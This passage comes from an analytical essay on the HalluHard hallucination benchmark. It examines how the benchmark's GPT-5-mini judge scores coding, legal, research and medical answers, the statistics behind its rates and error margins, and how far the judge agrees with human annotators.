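Function faults were more common than installation or import faults. Fan and colleagues suggest that, as with research papers, names are common online while details often appear only in the full text, which for code means the documentation. If that is right, many function faults probably concern arguments and behaviour, and relatively few are invented names, but the published results don't separate the two.

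### The earlier work on invented packages

Krishna and colleagues, whose template HalluHard uses for its coding questions, studied only invented packages. They found that how often a model invented packages depended on the model, its size, the programming language and how specific the request was. Models that scored higher on HumanEval, a test of writing short working programs, tended to invent fewer packages. Few models combined the best coding performance with a low rate of invented packages, which Krishna and colleagues took as a sign that developers were not optimizing coding models for security.

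*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) counts this study among the foundational ones, together with one by Spracklen and colleagues. (A crate is a Rust package.) *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the packages recommended in the Spracklen study did not exist, and that the models invented 205,474 different names. Both studies left open questions about less-studied languages. HalluHard partly fills that gap by using Elixir and Scala, and its function check covers mistakes that a count of package names would miss.

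A model that knows some real packages for a task can still fail to distinguish them reliably from plausible but invalid names. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B had to recommend Python packages for working with tools from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. Its answer included valid packages, such as `cffi` and `iris`, alongside `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which do not exist for Python.

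### One fault fails the whole answer

The coding judge is GPT-5-mini with web search. Its prompt requires it to check each category of fault in turn and to stop checking a category once it finds one example. If the first of five imports is invented, the judge doesn't check the other four. It then reports true or false for each category, with a short explanation and links to evidence. A single "true" marks the whole answer as a hallucination.

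The rate for code is therefore:

H = (answers with at least one fault) / (all answers)

Fan and colleagues check all 600 coding answers from each model instead of a sample.

Stopping early saves time but leaves the total number of faults unknown. An answer with one mistaken argument gets the same verdict as one that recommends five invented packages. The mistaken argument would probably cause an error that a programmer could fix in a minute, while the invented packages could expose the programmer to malicious code.

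*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports two other rates, which preserve more of this information. The micro rate is the share of all recommended packages that are invented. The macro rate is the average, across prompts, of the share of packages that are invented. Suppose one answer recommends two real packages and another recommends ten, five of them invented. The micro rate is 5/12, or 42%, the macro rate is 25%, and HalluHard's rate is 50%. In most of the study's tests, the micro rate was higher than the macro rate, so prompts with longer package lists also tended to produce a larger share of invented packages.

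HalluHard's rate also rises with the length of an answer, for the same reason that citations with more details fail more often. If each item has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five items fails about 10% of the time, and one with 20 items about 33%. A model can therefore improve its score by writing shorter programs that use fewer libraries. The rate also can't be compared with the share of invented packages in other studies.

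The same arithmetic applies to the judge's own mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects just one real item in 200, it will flag a faultless answer containing 40 items about 18% of the time. One false alarm is enough to flag the entire answer here, whereas a false alarm on a legal claim affects only that claim.

Fan and colleagues had people check samples of the judge's work on research and legal claims, but they report no such check for code, so the judge's error rate on code is unknown. The judge, GPT-5-mini, had a hallucination rate of 54.7% on its own coding answers when it wrote them without web search. It therefore depends heavily on its searches when it judges, but the printed prompt doesn't require it to open a package's documentation or run the code.

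### Existence instead of support

A function in a coding answer passes if the library contains it, even if the answer cites no source, whereas a statement in the other three domains passes if its cited source supports it. The test for code is closer to what Bang and colleagues call factuality than to HalluHard's own definition of hallucination.

HalluHard treats outdated knowledge more harshly in code than in medical answers, where an accurate report of a withdrawn guideline can pass. For example, the function `json.loads`, which reads JSON data, accepted an `encoding` argument in older versions of Python 3, but Python 3.9 removed it. A model that learned from older examples may still include the argument. This is grounded under HalluHard's definition, because training knowledge supports it, but the judge should flag the answer if it checks the current documentation. If its search returns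 an old manual page, it may accept the argument.

A package can also be real but written for a different language. The definition in *PackMonitor* includes names that are incompatible with the language's package system as well as names that don't exist. In the weather example, `ecmwfr` is a real R package. A judge that searched the web for it would find documentation, and might accept it in a Python program if it failed to detect the mismatch. HalluHard includes both Python and R, so such mix-ups could easily occur.

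The judge would make the opposite error with private packages, reporting a company's internal libraries as invented because search engines don't index them. HalluHard's questions ask for publicly available tools, so this should rarely affect its scores, but it would be a serious problem for a company that used the same prompt to check its own code. A package published last week may also be missing from search results.

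The hardest case is an invented package name that an attacker later registers. *PackMonitor* describes how attackers could pick the names that popular models invent most often. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs on its own, might then install the malicious package and let the attacker steal data. Once the package exists, it can pass the installation and import checks, so an answer that failed before the name was registered could pass afterward, when it is more dangerous.

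To check whether a package exists, looking it up in a package registry, the public catalogue from which programmers install packages, would be more reliable than a web search. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* checks recommended packages against saved copies of the registries, so anyone can repeat the check and get the same result. But the copy has to be recent, and the check needs a correction for modules that come with the language. Python's `json`, for example, needs no installation, so a simple lookup could count it as invented. The study reports its rates of invented packages with and without this correction because leaving it out can overstate them.

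A registry also can't show whether a package contains a particular function. To check that, software would have to install the package and inspect it, or run the program. HalluHard could use a registry to check package names and the language model to check claims about behaviour.

### Results by language

The table shows the share of coding answers that the judge flagged in the February 2026 results.

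| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 30.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% | 35.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 11.3% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 22.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 59.7% | 72.0% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 74.6% |

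Python had the lowest hallucination rate, or tied for it, in 16 of the 17 configurations. The exception was GPT-5.2-thinking without search, which had a slightly lower rate in R. Fan and colleagues see this as possible further evidence that models hallucinate more about niche subjects, since Python is by far the most widely used of the four languages.

That explanation is plausible, but the judge may contribute to the pattern. Documentation is harder to find for a real Elixir function than for a Python one, so the judge may wrongly reject more Elixir code. Answers in Scala and Elixir also need more detail, because projects in those languages normally list each package with a version number, while installing a package in Python or R usually takes only its name. A model can get the version wrong even when it names the right package. Human checks of a few dozen flagged answers in each language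 would show how much these effects matter.

The rate fell as model size increased, from 71.0% for GPT-5-nano to 54.7% for GPT-5-mini and 50.3% for GPT-5. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* used registry lookups and found the same trend in three other model families. In the DeepSeek family, for example, the average share of invented packages fell from 39.2% for the smaller model to 20.9% for the larger one. This agreement makes it less likely that HalluHard's trend is only a product of its judge.

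With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's hallucination rate fell in R, Scala and Elixir but rose in Python, from 28.7% to 34.7%. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, and its Python rate rose from 22.7% to 30.0%. Each language accounts for only about 150 answers per model, so either increase could be chance, but that is less likely because both models showed it. Reasoning may lead to longer programs with more to get wrong, and the models may have already known Python too well to benefit much from it.

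### Why search helped only one of the two models

Web search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on coding from 32.2% to 15.8%, the lowest of any configuration. But Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%. The Claude model could use search results, since search had cut its rate on the research questions from 84.0% to 29.6%.

Claude's increase of 3.3 percentage points, about 20 more flagged answers out of 600, may be due to chance. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) would be about 2.6 points. GPT-5.2-thinking's fall was almost seven times its standard error. Fan and colleagues also ran GLM-4.7 at three temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Its coding rate ranged from 57.5% to 60.3%, a difference nearly as large as Claude's increase, although Claude's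 own rate without search changed by only half a point in a similar test.

Even if the increase is due to chance, search didn't improve Claude's results nearly as much as it improved GPT-5.2-thinking's. Claude may have searched less often when it wrote code, since Fan and colleagues used each company's default search settings. The paper doesn't report the number of searches per answer, which would show whether this happened.

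The choice of judge may also have favoured GPT-5.2-thinking. The judge, GPT-5-mini, is also an OpenAI model, and if both used the same search tool, the judge would often have found the pages that GPT-5.2-thinking had relied on. Claude could have used equally good documentation that the judge's search didn't return. Grading the same answers with a judge from another company, or by running the code, would test this.

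## How verdicts become a hallucination rate

HalluHard calculates its percentages in two ways. For legal, research and medical questions, it counts claims:

H = (hallucinated claims) / (extracted and verifiable claims)

For code, the rate is the share of whole answers with at least one fault.

Fan and colleagues call both results the hallucination rate and average them into one score per model.

### From verdicts to a rate

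In an invented conversation about the law, the judge checks five claims from each of the first two answers, but the third answer contains only four. A court's website times out during one check, so that claim gets "N/A".

| Answer | Claims checked | Hallucinated | Supported | "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

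Five of the 14 claims are hallucinated, which gives a rate of 35.7%. Without the "N/A" claim, the rate is 5/13, or 38.5%.

The rate also depends on how the turns are combined. Fan and colleagues write that they average the rate across all three turns. In this example, the answers have rates of 20%, 40% and 50%, which average 36.7%, or 40.0% without the "N/A" claim. The same verdicts can therefore produce four different rates. In the real test, each turn combines claims from 100 conversations, so averaging by turn and pooling all the claims should give nearly the same result, unless some turns have far fewer claims than others.

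### Whether "N/A" claims count

The word "verifiable" in the formula suggests that "N/A" claims are left out of the total, but the paper doesn't state this explicitly. In the legal prompt, a claim can get "N/A" because it is an abstention, because the source won't load, or because the answer names a source without attributing anything to it. In all three cases the judge must also enter "No" in the hallucination field. A program that counted only the entries in that field would include these claims in the total and count them as not hallucinated.

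If "N/A" claims make up a share x of the checked claims, and the hallucination rate is h with them included, the rate without them is h/(1 − x). A rate of 30% would become 31.6% if one claim in 20 were "N/A", and 37.5% if one in five were. Fan and colleagues report the number of extracted claims for some models, but not how many of those were verifiable.

This could also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5.2-thinking retrieved more research papers than Claude Opus 4.5, which cited more encyclopedias, and publishers' websites probably block automated visitors more often than encyclopedias do. If "N/A" claims stay in the total, a model that cites papers gets a small advantage from every page that fails to load. Publishing the number of "N/A" verdicts for each model would show whether this affects the comparisons.

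The total for code is clearer, though it can also vary slightly. DeepSeek-Reasoner's coding rate of 74.6% can't come from exactly 600 answers, because 447 flagged answers would be 74.5% and 448 would be 74.7%. It does match 447 out of 599, so one answer was probably missing, which makes no practical difference.

### What the 30.2% average combines

The best-known number from the February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5's 30.2% with web search, is the plain average of its rates in the four domains:

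(33.0 + 29.6 + 29.2 + 29.0) / 4 = 30.2

The first three numbers are shares of claims, and the last is a share of coding answers. Each domain has equal weight, so a quarter of every model's score is based on answers rather than claims. The last column of the table leaves out the coding number.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average of all four | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
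| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 67.8% | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% | 77.5% |

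Leaving out coding hardly changes the result for Claude with search, but it nearly doubles its lead over GPT-5.2-thinking with search, from 8.0 to 15.1 percentage points. DeepSeek-Reasoner has a worse overall average than the other DeepSeek model, but a better one when coding is left out.

The average also doesn't show where web search helped. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's average hallucination rate fell by 15.6 points, entirely because of the three non-legal domains. Its legal rate rose by 2.1 points, a change small enough to be chance. Someone choosing a model for legal research would learn more from the legal rate than from the average.

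HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* ranks models by a single hallucination rate. Its summary puts both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search at about 30%, which is accurate for Claude but too low for GPT-5.2-thinking, whose rate is 38.2%.

### Why 30% does not mean 30% of answers

For the legal, research and medical questions, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 with search "still hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases", which readers could easily take to mean 30% of answers. The share of answers to these questions with at least one failed claim is probably far higher.

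If each claim fails independently with probability p, an answer with n claims has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one failure. With p = 0.30 and five claims, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The judge checks only five claims per answer, but the research answers that Fan and colleagues examined by hand contained about 13 each. With 13 claims, the chance rises to 99%.

Failures tend to occur together in the same answer, which lowers these figures. At one extreme, every claim fails in 30% of the answers and none fails in the rest. At the other, the failures are spread so evenly that every answer contains at least one. The published rate is compatible with these extremes and anything in between. Fan and colleagues could report the true share of answers that contain a failure, since they have the verdicts for each answer.

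For code, the hallucination rate is the share of answers that fail, while for medical questions it is the share of claims that do. Claude's nearly identical rates of 29.0% for coding and 29.2% for medical questions are therefore not evidence that it was equally reliable in both fields. If HalluHard graded medical answers the way it grades code, a claim-level rate of 29.2% would become about 82% for answers with five independent claims. Conversely, if each coding answer contained five packages or functions, 29.0% of answers would fail when only about 6.6% of those items were wrong.

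In the medical result, the judge found no adequate support for 29.2% of the cited statements it checked. A true statement fails if its citation is faulty, so "wrong" is too strong a word even for claims.

### How precise the rates are

Fan and colleagues write that up to 1,500 claims per domain give a "reliable and statistically meaningful estimate". If the claims were independent, the standard error of a rate p based on n claims would be:

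SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 30% and 1,500 claims, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, or ±2.3 points.

The 1,500 claims come from 100 conversations, and claims from the same conversation tend to pass or fail together. They concern the same subject, which may be well documented or obscure. They may also cite the same source, and if the model gets that source's year wrong, every claim that cites it fails. In the legal test, GPT-5.2 without reasoning made about two claims for each source it cited. The second and third answers also depend on what the model wrote in the first.

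Survey statisticians allow for this kind of grouping with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of claims per conversation, and ρ measures how similar claims from the same conversation are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different conversations, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. For a rate of 30% and 15 claims per conversation, the results are:

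| ρ | Equivalent number of independent claims | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | ±2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 625 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.2 | 395 | ±4.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±9.0 points |

The paper doesn't report ρ, but a value of 0.1 or 0.2 would be unsurprising. The tests of GLM-4.7 at three temperatures also suggest that the simple margin is too narrow. The model's hallucination rate in the legal domain was 67.7% at a temperature of 0, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1. This drop followed by a rise of nearly five points looks more like chance than an effect of temperature. GLM-4.7's average over all four domains stayed between 77.1% and 77.5% because changes in different domains partly cancelled out.

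Averaging four domains makes the overall score more precise than any single domain's rate. With ρ at 0.1, the margin for an average is roughly ±2 points. The 8.0-point difference between the two models with search is therefore much too large to be chance, but the 1.9-point difference between Claude Opus 4.5 without search (60.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (61.9%) could easily be due to chance.

The same caution applies to small differences within a domain. GPT-5.2's legal rate rose by 4.7 points between low and medium reasoning effort. With ρ at 0.1, this rise is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The 17.6-point fall between no reasoning and low effort is far larger than chance would explain.

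A comparison of two models on the same questions can be more precise than these margins suggest, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Calculating that precision requires the results for each question, not just the totals. The margins also don't account for mistakes by the judge, which can shift every model's rate in the same direction.

### What the second and third turns add

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the three domains where answers need citations, but fell in coding. According to The Decoder, one of the paper's charts shows an increase with each turn for every model tested. Each turn supplies at most 500 claims per domain, so a rise of a few points in one model could be chance, but a rise repeated across models is harder to attribute to chance.

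Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own mistakes, an effect that Sinha and colleagues called self-conditioning in 2025. To support this, Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first answers to research questions reappeared later.

| Model | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
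| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

The seven models repeated 137 of their 1,860 incorrect references, or about 7%. GPT-5.2 repeated the largest share but made relatively few errors, while DeepSeek-Reasoner made the most errors and repeated the smallest share.

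Repeated references can explain only a small part of any rise in the hallucination rate on research questions. Suppose each of GPT-5.2's 34 repeated references appeared in both later answers, and the judge checked one claim based on it each time. That would be 68 failures among up to 1,000 later claims. But GPT-5.2's overall rate on these questions was 79.4%, so about 54 of those 68 claims would probably have failed even with a new reference. Repetition would then add about 14 failures, or 1.4 percentage points. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 0.3 points. These estimates are rough because one repeated source can support several claims. Repetition could also matter more on legal questions, where the hallucination rate is lower.

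Self-conditioning could still have a larger effect without exact repetition. A model that has described a paper wrongly may later draw new unsupported conclusions from it, which the count of repeated references wouldn't include.

A simpler explanation, which the published results don't rule out, is that the questions get harder. After a broad first question about hearsay, for example, the user model might ask how one appeals court has applied an exception to statements about travel plans. The target model then has to recall less familiar cases, and Fan and colleagues found in their experiment with short questions that models struggle with obscure facts. Rates could therefore rise even if every first answer had no errors.

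Fan and colleagues attribute the fall in the hallucination rate for coding to the questions becoming narrower, which leaves less room for invention. HalluHard's scoring of code probably strengthens the trend, because a short fix has fewer chances to fail than a complete program.

Narrower questions could account for both trends, because a narrower question requires more obscure knowledge in law but often requires less code in coding. Self-conditioning alone doesn't explain why the hallucination rate falls in coding, since those conversations also include the target model's earlier mistakes.

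Conversation length may also contribute. The Decoder notes that earlier studies found models performing worse in long chats, which could happen even if the earlier text contains no errors.

A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could take the third question from each conversation, reword it so it makes sense on its own, and ask the same model in a new conversation. If the hallucination rate stayed as high, the question would be the main cause. If it fell, they could restore the conversation but correct the mistakes in the first two answers. If the rate then stayed low, the likely cause would be self-conditioning, and if it rose again, the likely cause would be the length of the conversation.

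### Contradictions between answers

HalluHard tests conversations but never compares one answer with another. It judges each legal, research or medical claim separately, and does the same for each coding answer. Suppose a model says that a court will admit a witness's testimony and cites a case that supports this. Two turns later, it says that the court will exclude the same testimony and cites a different case that supports that. Both claims can pass, and the contradiction does not raise the hallucination rate.

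If a model makes a false claim in its first answer and corrects it in the second, the false claim still counts as a hallucination, and the correction counts only as an ordinary supported claim. If the model repeats the false claim in all three answers, it can count three times, but only if the random sample includes it each time. The multi-turn rate therefore averages the verdicts on separate claims or coding answers, and doesn't measure whether the conversation is consistent.

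### Later results

In June 2026, Andriushchenko reported HalluHard results for two newer models without web search. The hallucination rate was 46.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 74.8% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

If these are averages over the same four domains, GPT-5.4-Thinking had a lower hallucination rate than every model tested without search in February. Its rate was 7.0 points below GPT-5.2-thinking's, a difference well outside the margin of error. GLM-5.2's rate was only 2.3 points below GLM-4.7's, which might be chance. The gap between the two companies' models grew from 23.3 to 28.0 points.

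GPT-5.2-thinking with search had a hallucination rate of 38.2%, lower than that of the newer GPT-5.4-Thinking without search. On this test, adding search reduced the rate more than switching to the newer model did.

The two averages don't show where the improvement occurred. A fall of 7.0 points could mean that GPT-5.4-Thinking's rate fell by that much in every domain, or that its coding rate fell by 28 points, from 32.2% to 4.2%, while its legal, research and medical rates didn't change.

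## How far the judge agrees with human readers

Fan and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones, once on research claims and once on legal claims, and concluded that the judge is reliable. Their results support this only for references, which the judge checks about as consistently as a person does. It is worse than a person at checking content, which largely determines the score.

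### The check on research claims

The two postgraduate annotators who tested the extractor on ten research answers also graded the references and content of the claims. Grading more than 120 claims took about ten hours, or roughly five minutes per claim. At that pace, the 1,500 claims that HalluHard samples for one model in one domain would take about 125 hours.

The annotators gave the same verdict on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic judges with the annotators' consensus: HalluHard's judge, one that uses OpenAI's web search, and SAFE, which reads only search-result snippets.

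| Judge | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's search-based judge | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The content column matters more for the hallucination rate. A claim that fails the reference check also fails the content check, so the content verdict nearly always determines whether the claim counts as a hallucination.

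HalluHard's judge had the best result on content, but the comparison covers only about 100 claims, so its three-point lead over the OpenAI judge is about three claims. The OpenAI judge was right and HalluHard's was wrong on at least one claim, about Carol Dweck's book, so HalluHard's judge must have been right on at least four claims that the OpenAI judge got wrong. If the two judges were equally good, five disagreements would still split four to one or more unevenly 37.5% of the time. The lead over SAFE is about six claims, which is stronger evidence but still weak.

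The consensus also makes all three judges look better than they would against a single reader. If it includes only the claims on which both annotators agreed, it leaves out 7.5% of the content verdicts, probably the hardest ones. When two people give opposite verdicts, a judge can match only one of them, so its average agreement with each person on those claims is 50%. Adding them back gives HalluHard's judge the following agreement with a single annotator:

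- references: 0.935 × 97.0% + 0.065 × 50% ≈ 93.9%
- content: 0.925 × 87.9% + 0.075 × 50% ≈ 85.1%

The annotators agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on references and 92.5% of the time on content. The judge agrees with a person about as often as another person does on references, but about seven percentage points less often on content.

These figures are imprecise. For 100 independent claims, an agreement rate of 87.9% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points. The real margin is probably wider because the claims come from only ten answers.

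### The check on legal claims

For the legal questions, Fan and colleagues randomly selected 100 claims that the judge had graded. One annotator with internet access checked each decision and agreed with 94% of the reference verdicts and 86% of the content verdicts. Some of the 14 content disagreements may have come from reference errors, as probably happened with *Chapa*.

Only one annotator took part in this check, so there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare with the 86%. The annotator also reviewed the judge's verdicts instead of grading the claims from scratch, and may have been swayed by a plausible explanation from the judge.

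A small experiment in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) shows how readily people can give way to a model. Experts marked irrelevant passages in research reports, then saw 151 cases where a language model disagreed with them, with its reasoning where available. They kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time and otherwise switched to the model's answer or called the difference subjective. The model may have been right in many of these cases, so the experiment doesn't prove that its reasoning misled anyone. But it is a good reason to have annotators decide before they see the judge's verdict.

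Fan and colleagues report no human check of medical claims. Studies of other medical judges can't substitute for one, because their results vary too much from task to task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found agreement with experts as high as 0.88 for assessing medical image quality, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. In another study it covered, kappa was only 0.59, with raw agreement of 0.80.

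### Agreement by chance

An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless you know what share of the claims failed. If 84% of the claims in a sample are unsupported, a judge that rejected every claim without checking it would agree with a careful human 84% of the time.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

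Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the annotators each flag a share q of the claims, they would agree by chance on q² + (1 − q)² of them. The table shows the kappa that an agreement rate of 87.9% would give for three values of q.

| Share of claims flagged | Agreement expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.76 |
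| 84% | 73% | 0.55 |

HalluHard's content failure rates on the research questions range from about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search to 84% without it, so any of these values is possible. Fan and colleagues don't report how many of the checked claims the annotators considered unsupported, a count that would show which value is correct.

Results from other benchmarks can't be used to convert raw agreement to kappa, because the difference between the two varies by benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared them for 21 language-model judges. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, raw agreement was higher than kappa by 38.6 percentage points on average, and a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. On RewardBench, the average difference was 10.2 points.

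*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that kappa can fall towards zero when one kind of verdict is rare, even if the judge handles the rare cases well. Two separate numbers are more useful: the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches, and the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. They can also be used to correct the hallucination rate for the judge's errors.

### How the judge's errors change the score

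With an agreement rate of 88%, the measured hallucination rate can be off by up to 12 percentage points, depending on how the judge's errors split between false alarms and misses. If the two are equally numerous, they cancel out and the rate is correct. If all the errors are false alarms, a measured rate of 30% means a true rate of 18%, and if they are all misses, it means 42%.

Let s be the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. If the true hallucination rate is t, the measured rate h is:

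h = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (h − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They use it to estimate the share of correct answers, but it works the same way for the share of hallucinations.

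Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If 250 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it catches 225 of them and wrongly flags 75 of the other 750. It flags 300 claims in total, so the measured rate is 30% when the true rate is 25%. For the same judge, a measured rate of 84% means a true rate of 92.5%. This judge's measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 50% and too low when it is above that.

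The next table adds two other hypothetical judges.

| Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | True rate if 30% is measured | True rate if 84% is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 25.0% | 92.5% |
| 97% | 10% | 23.0% | 85.1% |
| 97% | 20% | 13.0% | 83.1% |

False alarms matter most for models with low hallucination rates, because most of their claims are supported and so could be wrongly flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged 20% of supported claims instead of 10%, a measured hallucination rate of 30% would imply a true rate of 13% instead of 23%. The true rate implied by a measured rate of 84% would hardly change.

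The published results put limits on the judge's errors. As long as it flags unsupported claims more often than supported ones, the measured rate must lie between f and s. On the research questions, the judge flagged 96.9% of GPT-5-nano's claims, so it must have caught about 97% or more of that model's unsupported claims. It flagged 29.6% of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 with search, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 30% of that model's supported claims. HalluHard's judge must therefore have caught a larger share of GPT-5-nano's unsupported claims than the hypothetical judge that catches only 90%, although it might catch only 90% for a model with subtler errors.

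If s and f are the same for every model, correcting the rates doesn't change the ranking, but it widens the gaps between models. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's measured rate on the research questions by 54.4 points. If the judge catches 90% of hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true reduction would be 54.4 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 68 points.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the human labels. In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled answers, half correct and half incorrect, to get a 95% interval less than ten points wide. With 100 labelled claims, 30 of them unsupported, the corrected rate of 25% would have a margin of about ±7 points, even if the measured rate were exact. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error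 in the numerator.

Fan and colleagues already have the labels to correct roughly for the judge's errors on research and legal claims. They would need to report how many supported claims the judge flagged and how many unsupported claims it accepted.

### Models from the judge's own family

Using one correction for every model assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. That may not hold, because the judge, GPT-5-mini, comes from OpenAI, as do seven of the 17 configurations it grades.

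*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to other models from their own family. This could be favouritism, or the family's answers could be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several attempts to separate the two explanations, including one that adjusted for answer quality and still found a bias towards the judge's family.

In much of this research, judges rate overall quality, which leaves more room for taste than checking a claim against a document does. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own answers even when they marked separate criteria. The bias grew with answer length on a medical benchmark and a coding benchmark. HalluHard's judge checks one short claim at a time in three domains, which may limit any bias, but it reads whole answers when it grades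 code.

A bias towards OpenAI models couldn't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 with search has the lowest average hallucination rate, because it would make Claude's lead over GPT-5.2-thinking with search look smaller than it is. But without search, GPT-5.2-thinking leads on the research questions, with a rate of 75.3% compared with Claude's 84.0%, and bias could explain that lead. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of both models' supported claims, but caught 97% of Claude's unsupported claims and only 87% of GPT-5.2-thinking's, both true rates would be about 85%.

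There is no evidence that HalluHard's judge is biased to this extent. Fan and colleagues could test for bias by having people label equal numbers of claims from OpenAI and Anthropic models, without knowing which model wrote each one, and comparing the judge's errors on the two groups.

### Two studies of similar judges

Two studies from 2026 tested judges that do nearly the same job as HalluHard's content check. The judges were mostly too lenient in one study and mostly too strict in the other.

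Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI studied the judge for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that grades long research reports. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, decides whether excerpts from the cited sources support each claim. At first, experts chose which claims to assess, but they often chose different claims from the judge. The team therefore ran a second study in which 15 researchers in language processing and AI assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. These researchers could call a claim fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it, which is also HalluHard's rule.

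The judge and the researchers agreed on whether a claim was fully supported in 69% of cases, and on whether an individual citation supported its claim in 75%. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that a researcher rejected. The judge was therefore too lenient on about 26% of all claims and too strict on about 5%, so the share of claims it rejected was more than 20 points lower than the researchers'. Many of the disagreements involved confusing claims from one system, Elicit. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations.

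In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PwC tested eight judges, including GPT-5-mini. They started with a long report on 25 topics and deliberately added errors to about 60% of its claims. In one claim, they described the Taylor series as a finite sum, although the cited textbook defines it as infinite. The report yielded 624 pairs of claims and citations. Six language models labelled each pair, and a person reviewed all the labels and resolved the models' disagreements.

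Only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with 81.6% of the labels. GPT-5-mini had a kappa of 0.649 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.710. These scores imply the following counts:

| | GPT-5-mini accepted | GPT-5-mini rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the labels | 77 | 38 |
| Unsupported, according to the labels | 25 | 484 |

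GPT-5-mini therefore agreed with about 90% of the labels, slightly more than the 87.9% for HalluHard's judge on research content. Yet it wrongly rejected a third of the supported citations, and the other judges rejected between 18% and 47%. The eight judges were much better at catching the deliberate errors, rejecting on average about 86% of the claims with the subtlest changes and almost all of those that reversed the source's meaning.

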